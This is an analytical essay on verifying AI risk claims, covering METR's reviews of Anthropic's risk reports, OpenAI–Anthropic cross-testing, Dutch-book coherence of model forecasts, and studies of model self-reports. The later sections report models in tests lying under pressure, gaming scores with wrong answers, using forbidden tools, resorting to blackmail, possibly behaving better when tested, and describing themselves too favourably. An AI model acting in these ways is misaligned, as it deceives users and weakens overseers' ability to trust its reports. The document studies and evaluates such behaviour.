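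Regulators have also limited how much a bank can gain from optimistic risk estimates. Under a 2017 Basel agreement, a bank can't use its own models to bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give.

### A second opinion on Anthropic's risk report

AI has nothing like a syndicate, in which many judges with different stakes rate thousands of the same objects. The closest equivalent is an outside evaluator's review of a developer's own risk statement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed one section of the risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. The section covers automated research and development (R&D), the danger that a model could take over research in AI or another field, with catastrophic results. Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model at the time, and for any less capable model.

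It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, because the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It used AI research, the field Anthropic knows best, as an early proxy for other fields, and concluded that the risk in every field was very low. The claim about entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests.

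METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review drew on the public text and on material Anthropic gave METR: the survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up.

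Many of its objections concern the survey. On the main question, whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%. The survey's title and opening line linked it to a decision about Anthropic's safety level, and the label above the main question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people toward low answers.

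Five of the 16 initially answered higher than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard. But following up on only the high answers can correct errors in just one direction, because anyone who misread the question and answered too low kept that answer. One of the five never directly answered the question as intended, yet the report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's original review objected to that claim, and its updated review assumes that Anthropic will correct it.

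METR also questioned the reasoning Anthropic built on the survey. Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before, say, dangerous biology. A model could also speed up AI research enormously without automating all of it, for example by writing the code, running the experiments and analyzing the results while people chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It rated the reasoning and the claim separately:

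| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

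METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. In February, Anthropic could not yet have had the evidence from those months of use.

METR's risk level matches Anthropic's, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic's method is sound, because the method might give the same reassuring answer about a more dangerous model. An observer who compared only the two levels might still take the second opinion as support for the first. Neither party gave a number, so they may also disagree about the size of the risk. One could mean one chance in 10,000 by "very low" and the other one in 100.

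### Who controls the second opinion

Under the terms of the February review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove sensitive passages. It did neither, and it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. But if developers block the harshest reviews, any collection of published ones will agree with the developers too often, just as selective publication of drug trials can make every sponsor's drug look good.

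Anthropic had the same powers over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied only on the company's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic again removed nothing. The same month, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they feared for their trade secrets.

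Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. METR published the first results in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic differed here on how capable the models were, which tests a developer's judgment more directly than an objection to its reasoning does.

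According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. Readers now have a better-informed second opinion than they had in the spring, but they can check less of the argument behind it.

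A few reviews of one developer by one evaluator also can't reveal the kind of pattern that Plosser and Santos found. They studied 15 banks whose need for capital differed and changed over time. A comparable study of AI would need several evaluators, some with more to gain than others, rating the same models on the same numerical scale.

### When rivals test each other's models

A rival has the opposite interest from a developer, and between them they may bracket the truth. Suppose A and B each run the same safety test on both of their models, with these invented scores:

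| Tester | A's model | B's model | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 84 | 86 | −2 |

This is the loop test from the drug trials with only two developers in the loop, so the 12-point difference between the two leads measures the testers' combined favoritism toward their own models. If A is also a stricter tester than B, A's strictness lowers both scores in A's row and leaves the lead unchanged.

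In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models. Each ran its own safety tests on models that the other had released, after both had relaxed some outside safeguards that would have interfered. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 beside those for four of its own models. (All of them are several generations old by now.)

The results favored OpenAI's models on some tests and the Claude models on others. The Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. They did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false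 statements. Which behavior is safer depends on how much harm a refusal does compared with a wrong answer.

OpenAI warned that these were not like-for-like comparisons, and the details it gave show distortions in both directions. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for prompts that worked against particular models, and OpenAI then gave the same prompts to the others. OpenAI had built the test to probe its own models, so this probably favored Claude. In one of the jailbreak tests, the automatic grader made more mistakes on the Claude models, often by marking a tactful refusal as a failure. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of Claude's apparent shortfall on that test to the grader. Because OpenAI reported this, it was very likely not trying to make its rival look bad.

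Each company's results for its own systems can't be compared item by item with its rival's results for the same systems, because the two companies used different tests. Anthropic's tests covered some behavior, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI's did not. If the leads in the invented table came from two different tests, the 12 points might reflect what each test measured rather than who ran it.

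Only broad findings can be compared. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models that reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI also said that Anthropic's good results for o3 matched its own internal findings. This is mild evidence against a large bias in either company's view of o3, though OpenAI reported the match after seeing Anthropic's results.

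The two companies later discussed doing this again under contract. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had nearly reached an agreement. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding, and neither company would have kept the other's data. It would have covered only models already on sale, leaving out unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

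OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their plan to test each other's AI for unknown reasons, according to a podcast quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). Ehsan suggests that a tester could use its rival's answers to train a cheaper copy of the model, and that a rival's written warning could hurt the developer in court if it released the model anyway. If the legal risk is real, a developer has most reason to avoid a rival's test when it expects a bad result, so the tests that do take place may be the ones with reassuring results. OpenAI was still working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on other safety steps that month, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

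A developer doesn't need a deal with other developers to test models that anyone can buy. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran the same simulations on models from six developers, including at least six of its own, to look for harmful behavior when models act as agents. Anthropic used the same tests for every model, but the results come from only one assessor. To compare assessors, another developer would have to run the same simulations on the same versions of the models.

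## Do the stated probabilities fit together as a set?

Two assessors can contradict each other even when they answer different questions. If one puts the chance of a flood in a town this year at 5%, and the other puts the chance of a flood anywhere in the surrounding county at 2%, they can't both be right, because a flood in the town is also a flood in the county. A set of probabilities is coherent if it fits at least one probability distribution, meaning that 100% can be divided among all the possible outcomes in a way that gives every number in the set. The two flood figures are incoherent because no such division gives both.

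### Bets that win whatever happens

The standard test of coherence is to imagine betting against whoever stated the probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone gives a statement a 51% chance of being true and a 51% chance of being false. If she treats these as fair prices, she will pay 51 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet will pay, so she spends $1.02 to get back $1, and the seller earns 2 cents. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. If both of her probabilities were 49%, the other side would buy the two bets from her for 98 cents and again earn 2 cents.

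The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that one half of the theorem follows from considering expectations. If the probabilities are coherent, some distribution fits them all, and under that distribution every bet at the stated prices has an expected profit of zero. A Dutch book wins in every outcome, so its expected profit would be positive, and therefore none can exist.

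An observer can work out whether a Dutch book exists from the stated numbers and the logical relations between the events, even if no one places the bets and the outcome is unknown. The test therefore works for catastrophes that have never occurred.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked, where the stake is the amount a bet pays if it wins. A stake of b on an event with stated probability p earns b × (1 − p) if the event happens and loses b × p if it doesn't. The bettor may bet for or against each event, and divides $1 of stakes among the bets to make the worst-case profit as large as possible. Against the person with two probabilities of 51%, the bettor does best by staking 50 cents against each event, which guarantees a profit of 1 cent.

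This profit equals the smallest amount d for which moving each stated probability by at most d makes the set coherent. In the example, lowering both probabilities by one percentage point to 50% is enough. The profit can't be larger than d because no bettor can guarantee a profit at the coherent prices, and moving each price by at most d changes the result of a $1 stake by at most d. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, shows that the bettor can always guarantee a profit of d.

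Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the measure with a language model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next day, in units of its usual daily variation:

| Event | Stated probability | Bettor's stake | Nearest coherent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | 1/3 for | 0.4111 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | 1/3 for | 0.3944 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | 1/3 against | 0.8056 |

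The first two events make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The bettor pays 26.11 cents for the two bets on the parts and receives 27.22 cents for the bet on the whole. If the return falls in either part, she wins a third of a dollar on one bet and owes the same amount on another. If it falls outside the range, no bet pays out. Either way, she keeps 1.11 cents. Moving each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 restores coherence, up to rounding in the last digit.

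### Language models that contradict themselves

Andrews and Sarkar used this measure to test 15 language models on 100 stock-days, each pairing one stock with one date in late 2025. They showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without its name. They then divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability that the return would fall within each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three of these ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers.

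The average guaranteed profit ranged from $0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making Mistral's answers coherent would have required changing at least one of the 14 probabilities by about 20 percentage points. Rounding could account for at most $0.00005 of profit per dollar staked.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The rank correlation between profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both measures. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some of the models may have seen the stock prices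 during training, which could have distorted their accuracy scores.

The researchers examined GPT-OSS-120B more closely. It gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. Its answers became less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much less coherent when the person mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one session.

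Earlier tests used simpler rules. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a record can only improve. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to ten rules. The researchers took questions from prediction websites and news articles, had a language model build logically related questions from them, and put each question to a forecaster separately. One rule is that the chance of two events both happening must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens. They measured how badly each forecaster broke the rules, then compared this with its Brier score after the outcomes were known.

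The overall correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For the rule about two events both happening, it reached 0.92. But for the rule most relevant to A to E, which is about at least one of two events happening, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.24, so breaking that rule was almost no guide to accuracy. Part of the overall link exists because better models do better at most things. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their forecasting errors, at 0.38 and 0.55 for the two sets of questions.

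Paleka and colleagues also adjusted one model's answers to make them more consistent. This reduced violations of the targeted rules, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or make the answers more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks.

Checking rules one at a time can also miss a contradiction. Suppose A, B and C each put their chance of being first to a milestone at 50%. Any two add up to 100%, so every pair passes, but all three add up to 150%. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would catch this because it covers the whole set at once.

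### When separate groups judge the parts

A single model gave all the answers in those experiments. When different people judge different parts of the same whole, their answers can be just as incoherent even if nobody has anything to gain, as in the example of the imaginary country of Oloram.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 52 physicians the same description of a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for leaving the hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

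*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers an explanation. People assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and an event seems more probable when its description lists specific possibilities. In one experiment, people put the chance that an American would die of natural causes at 58%. Others put cancer at 18%, heart attack at 22% and other natural causes at 33%, a total of 73%. A physician asked only about survival beyond ten years will similarly give too little weight to the three outcomes the question doesn't mention.

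The theory predicts that the excess will disappear when there are only two possibilities, because each question then implies the other answer. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, or 99% in total. This counts against the simpler explanation that people overrate whatever they are asked about.

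Another possible cause is that people pull every estimate toward 50%. If someone moves each estimate a tenth of the way there, two exclusive events with probabilities of 20% each become 23% each, for a total of 46%, but the probability that either one happens rises only from 40% to 41%. The probabilities of an event and its opposite would still add up to 100%. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that four older language models made errors that fit this pattern, as people do. But an equal pull can't explain the physicians' answers. To produce a total of 164%, it would have to move every estimate 64% of the way to 50%, which would leave no answer below 32%, and two of the average answers were lower than that.

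### Repairing a panel's forecasts

If a panel's forecasts are incoherent, an analyst can look for the coherent set closest to them. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), a blog post on the philosophy of probability, calls this "minimal mutilation" of what the experts said. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues developed a fast method that minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the forecasts.

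They give an example in which every judge is coherent but the panel is not. Each of three judges forecasts only two of the three events:

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 75% | 60% | – | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Second event | 20% | – | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Both events | – | 40% | 0% | 20% | 15% |

On average, the judges give a higher probability to both events happening than to the second one happening, which is impossible. By our calculation, the repair moves both averages to 15%, halfway between them. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) argues that such methods let experts skip questions they don't feel able to answer. AI developers who each judge only their own model are an extreme case of experts skipping questions.

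Predd and colleagues tested their method on five sets of forecasts, each from a panel of 17 to 47 people who judged 34 events apiece. The table shows the panel members' average Brier scores with their own forecasts, with simple averages in place of those forecasts, and with the whole panel's repaired forecasts in their place.

| Subject | Own forecasts | Simple averages | Repaired panel forecasts |
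|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The repaired forecasts did best in every case. For stocks, though, they were barely better than answering 50% every time, so most of the improvement there came from removing forecasts that were worse than guessing.

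Repair can never increase the total squared error. Suppose a panel gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite also a 60% chance. If the event happens, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Repair moves both probabilities to 50%, and the total falls to 0.50. But the forecast for the event itself gets worse, because 60% was closer to the truth than 50%. The guarantee applies only to the total error across the set, which may be why Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain on the questions they had started with.

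Least-squares repair also treats every forecast as equally trustworthy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* addresses the problem that some judges deserve more weight than others. Analysts have no record of past AI catastrophe forecasts and outcomes from which to learn such weights.

Even the smallest repair can give an absurd result. For the physicians' four averages, it would lower the three largest by 16.7 points each and reduce the chance of dying in the hospital from 14% to zero. The size of the repair is a good measure of how badly the answers conflict, but it doesn't justify treating the patient as certain to leave the hospital alive.

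### Honest people with incoherent answers

A Dutch book against one person shows that her probabilities can't all be right, which she could have discovered without new evidence. A Dutch book against a group proves less, because the members may know different things.

Suppose Ann has seen dark clouds and gives rain a 70% chance, while Ben has seen only the monthly averages and gives it 40%. A bettor can buy a bet from Ben for 40 cents that pays $1 if it rains, then sell the same bet to Ann for 70 cents. The bettor keeps 30 cents whether or not it rains, so Ann and Ben together are certain to lose that amount. But neither has accepted a sure loss individually, since Ann gains if it rains and Ben gains if it doesn't. To show that either of them is irrational, we would have to show that they misjudged the evidence they had.

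The same thing can happen within one language model. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) imagines a model trained on texts by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. If the first author wrote 70% of the texts in one style and 30% of those in another, the model should give the claim a 70% chance when a question is in the first style and a 30% chance when it is in the second. Both answers correctly predict the text, yet a bettor could earn 40 cents on a pair of $1 bets whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy still considers this a defect once people use the model, because a user's choice of wording is no evidence about the claim. A developer's answers about its own model are defective for the same reason if they change with the wording of the question.

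### Five answers of 1% and an industry figure of 10%

The outside body can apply all this to the five developers' claims about absolute risk. A to E have each said that their own model has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe within a year. The chance that at least one of the five models causes it can't be lower than the largest single figure, and it can't be higher than the sum. For the five answers of 1%, the limits are therefore 1% and 5%:

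| How the risks are connected | Chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Either all five models cause one or none does | 1% |
| Independent | 4.9% |
| No two models cause one in the same year | 5% |

Suppose an outside forecaster puts the chance that at least one of the same five models causes the same kind of catastrophe in the same year at 10% (an invented figure). The six numbers are incoherent however the risks are connected, because the developers' figures of 1% each allow a combined chance of at most 5%. Spreading the 5-point correction evenly over the six numbers moves each by 5/6, or 0.83, of a percentage point. The developers' figures rise to 1.83% and the industry figure falls to 9.17%, which is the sum of the developers' new figures.

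A bettor could guarantee the same 0.83 cents per dollar by staking a sixth of a dollar on each of the five developers' models causing the catastrophe, and a sixth against any of them causing it. If no model causes it, no bet pays out and the bettor keeps the 0.83 cents. If one does, the win and the loss cancel out, which leaves the same profit. If several do, the bettor earns more.

A smaller adjustment would not make the figures consistent, but the correction doesn't have to be spread evenly across them. The only wrong figure could be the forecaster's, which would be 5 points too high, or A's, in which case the true risk is at least 6%. If the industry figure is accurate and five developers were too optimistic, an even correction would still change the industry figure.

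A change of 0.83 points also nearly doubles each developer's figure, so it is larger than it sounds. Paleka and colleagues chose a measure that is more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%. For rare catastrophes, we can do something similar by calculating the factor by which the figures must change. If we multiply each of the five 1% answers by 1.41 and divide the 10% by 1.41, the sum of the five and the reduced figure are both about 7.1%. So at least one of the six numbers must change by a factor of 1.41 or more.

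The physicians' error can't explain this conflict, because it makes the parts add up to more than the whole, and here they add up to less. Pulling small estimates toward 50% would also make the parts too large. Bias in the developers' favor would push the sum in the observed direction, but so would excessive pessimism by the forecaster.

Private evidence could also produce the conflict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five models has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 6% for a flawed model and 1% for a sound one, so before any tests the right estimate for each model is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. If no two models can cause a catastrophe in the same year, a forecaster who has seen no test results should put the combined risk at 10%.

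Each developer then tests its own model and learns for certain whether it is flawed. If the flaws are independent, there is a 33% chance that all five models are sound. In that case every developer should say 1%, for a total of 5%, although the forecaster is still right to say 10%. There is a 41% chance that exactly one model is flawed, which makes the total 10%, and a 26% chance that more than one is flawed, which makes the total higher. The total averages 10% over all these cases, as it should if nobody is biased, so one low total is weak evidence of bias. If the developers showed the forecaster their test results and the conflict remained, private evidence would no longer explain it.

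The conflict disappears if the 10% covers more than the five answers do. It might include a sixth developer, or models that anyone can download and modify. Developers A to E could then account for at most 5 of the 10 percentage points, and the other sources for the rest. The forecaster might also count any attack that kills more than 1,000 people, while the developers count only those that kill more than 10,000.

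Different time spans have the same effect. If the 10% covers ten years and each developer's risk stays at 1% a year, the limits for the five models over the whole period are 1% and 50%, so 10% is well within them. Before using a real industry-wide estimate in this check, an observer has to confirm that it covers the same models, events and period as the developers' figures.

A perfectly coherent set of probabilities can still be entirely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster whose certainty that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent but useless. Dragonevskiy trained language models to avoid Dutch books and found that the largest one became almost perfectly coherent partly by giving most claims a probability close to 0% or 100%.

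The worry with risk estimates is that they may share a bias toward low numbers. Dividing a coherent set of catastrophe probabilities by ten gives another coherent set, because nine-tenths of each disaster's probability moves to the outcome in which no disaster happens. If every developer and the forecaster understated the risk tenfold, their estimates would still pass the check.

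## Do AI models describe themselves more favourably than AI in general?

Asking each judge the same question twice, once about itself and once about the group, can reveal a bias that lowers only the judges' estimates of their own risk, but not one that lowers every estimate. Researchers have tried this method with AI models, which will answer far more such questions than their developers would.

Suppose the outside body asks the models of A to E, and not the developers, how often they would lie to a customer to close a sale. It then asks each model for the average of all five (invented answers, in cases out of 100):

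| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often would you lie? | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| How often would the five lie on average? | 20 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If all ten answers were right, the first row would give the five true rates and every answer in the second row would be the average of those rates, so both rows would have the same average. The averages differ by 14 points. This gap doesn't show whether the self-descriptions are too low, the group figures are too high, or both.

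Private evidence could explain such a gap on one question, but not a gap in the same direction on question after question.

### Nine tests of what models do

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, put a version of this pair of questions to nine models from six labs. Six of the models were small or mid-sized. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, making twelve model entries in total.

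The researchers first measured the models' behaviour in nine tests, each divided into conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on a subject such as law, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. Each subject is one condition, and the rate for that condition is the share of correct answers the model abandons.

A high rate is also harmful in five other tests. These measure how often a model picks an answer it believes is wrong in order to earn more points, uses a forbidden tool under pressure, lies under pressure, breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer, or turns to acts such as blackmail when its goals are threatened. The last three tests cover accuracy on exam questions, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, and how often the airline agent hands a customer over to a human.

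Next, the researchers described each situation and asked the model in how many of 100 such cases it would act in the stated way. They asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". In a second version, the model also saw the exact test items and predicted the result for each one. (In the tests that run over many steps, it saw only the opening.)

Finally, they compared the answers with the measured rates by calculating a correlation across the conditions. It is 1 if the answers rise and fall exactly in line with the rates, and 0 if they are no guide to them. They fixed the wording of the questions on one part of the conditions and calculated the results on the rest:

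| What the model saw | Correlation of answers about itself | Correlation of answers about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 |

The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance, so asking about AI in general did not measurably reduce accuracy. The average of what the *other* models predicted for themselves was more accurate than either, at +0.35. Each model's item-by-item predictions fit its own behavior at +0.27 and the other models' behavior at +0.25. The frontier models' plain self-descriptions were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models.

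A model that knows so little about itself in particular has little private evidence to justify a favourable answer. This argument isn't conclusive, because the correlations measure only whether a model knows in which situations it behaves worse. A model could lack that knowledge and still know that it is safer than most.

Other studies from 2026 also found that self-descriptions are a poor guide to the individual model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had models rate their own habits and had 151 people rate samples of their writing. The average correlation between the models' ratings and the people's was only 0.09, and for caution it was −0.14. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, gave models' self-descriptions to other models as instructions. On average, this did not bring the other models'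 choices any closer to those of the model that wrote the description, although a plain list of that model's answers did.

Models can also mispredict their own answer to a single question. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a simple math problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the statement would not change their answer, but GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

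However, some evidence suggests that models' accounts of themselves can be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than other models' explanations were. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that self-descriptions can match behavior when the questions are about a specific behavior and are asked in the same session as the test, but warns that the match may not carry over to other settings.

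### Lower figures for "you"

On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rate for AI in general (95% confidence interval 11 to 19). When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 12). Sampling error is unlikely to explain either difference.

Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after unblinding the test data, and they call it descriptive. Researchers who have seen their results can choose the most striking comparison, even without meaning to. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted in advance only that self-descriptions would not exceed the measured rates on average, and this held on all eight tests the prediction covered. No other 2026 study compares self-descriptions with descriptions of AI in general, so the 15-point difference comes from only one study.

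On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, the models put themselves 7 points above AI in general, or 2 points above when shown the items. So they did not simply give lower numbers whenever a question was about them. Asking about them rather than AI in general made almost no difference for demographic bias, which the researchers scored as a difference between groups, with neither direction flattering.

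Many of the low figures were flat denials. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, the researchers changed only whom the final question was about. For "you", 72% of answers were exactly 0, compared with 49% for a typical AI assistant. The replies suggest that the models interpreted the two questions differently. They often stated a policy when asked about themselves ("I would not"), but estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. Similarly, a driver asked how often he runs red lights might answer "I don't", meaning that he tries to follow that rule.

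If so, the low figures may partly come from a misunderstanding, as when people treat a question about proportions as a request for a rating. But explaining the question more fully didn't help. When the researchers explained that the behavior was picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average predicted rate for itself fell from 75% to 0%.

### Who is "AI in general"?

The two averages must match only if "capable AI agents in general" means exactly the models that answered, with each counted equally, and nobody gave the models that definition. Their answers about AI in general may have been about older systems, or about models whose users have removed the safeguards. If such systems behave worse, the tested models' judgments of themselves and of AI in general can both be accurate. Similarly, drivers who volunteer for a survey may be safer than the other drivers in their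 state.

As an invented example, suppose that the tested models misbehave in 10% of cases and other models in 40%, and that the tested models interpret "AI in general" as an equal mix of the two groups. The correct answers are then 10% for themselves and 25% for AI in general, a gap of 15 percentage points without any bias.

The exact wording of the generic question probably doesn't matter much, because replacing "you" with a typical assistant in the follow-up had about the same effect on accuracy as the original, longer wording. But the follow-up can't show which systems the models' generic answers referred to.

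### Which of the two answers is wrong?

To find out whether the self-descriptions are wrong, we have to compare them with what the same models did. The table gives the average error (the stated rate minus the measured rate) in percentage points. A negative number means the stated rate was too low.

| Harmful behavior | Itself, from a description | AI in general, from a description | Itself, items shown | AI in general, items shown |
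|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | −8 | +5 | −9 | −1 |
| Picking a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 | −21 | −16 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 | −5 | −1 | +6 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 | −29 | −19 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | +15 | +28 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 | −33 | −18 |

The models' self-descriptions were lower than the measured rates in eleven of the twelve comparisons, so on these tests they erred in the models' favor. The answers about AI in general were closer to the measured rates in nine of the twelve.

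In the largest gap, the models, given only a description, estimated that they would pick wrong answers to earn points at a rate 32 percentage points below that of AI in general. An observer who had only these estimates would have been misled, because the models were almost right about themselves and nearly the whole gap came from overestimating the rate for AI in general.

A small gap can be just as misleading. For forbidden tools, the models' answers from a description about themselves and about AI in general differed by only about 6 points, yet the answers about themselves were 42 points too low. The answers about AI in general were nearly as inaccurate, so most of the error was a shared bias that comparing them could not reveal. The benchmark, like China's national GDP figure, had much the same fault as what it was supposed to check.

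The answers about AI in general were also typically no more accurate than those about "you". Across all nine tests, the average error, regardless of direction, was 25 points for "you" and 27 for AI in general when the answers were based on a description, and 23 and 24 when the items were shown. The answers about AI in general err in both directions, so more of their errors cancel out in an average that counts direction.

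Measured behavior may also be misleading, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Blandfort and Pawar had no way to detect this. If it happened, the true rates of harmful behavior are higher than the measured ones, and most of the self-descriptions are even less accurate than they appear.

### Do models overstate their altruism by 12 points?

An earlier study also found that models describe themselves too favorably. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested 24 models and reported that they rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on average but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. For 18 of them, the self-rating was at least 5 percentage points higher than the measured behavior. Because the study compares each model with its own behavior, it doesn't have to define which systems count as AI in general. But the 12-point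 gap shows that models overstate their altruism only if both percentages measure the same thing.

The first figure comes from a questionnaire. Each model rated from 1 to 7 how much it agreed with 15 statements, such as that it usually encourages users to do small favors. The average was 5.65, which Andric converted to a percentage as (5.65 − 1) / 6. The second figure is the share of unselfish choices in 17 two-option dilemmas, which every model answered three times.

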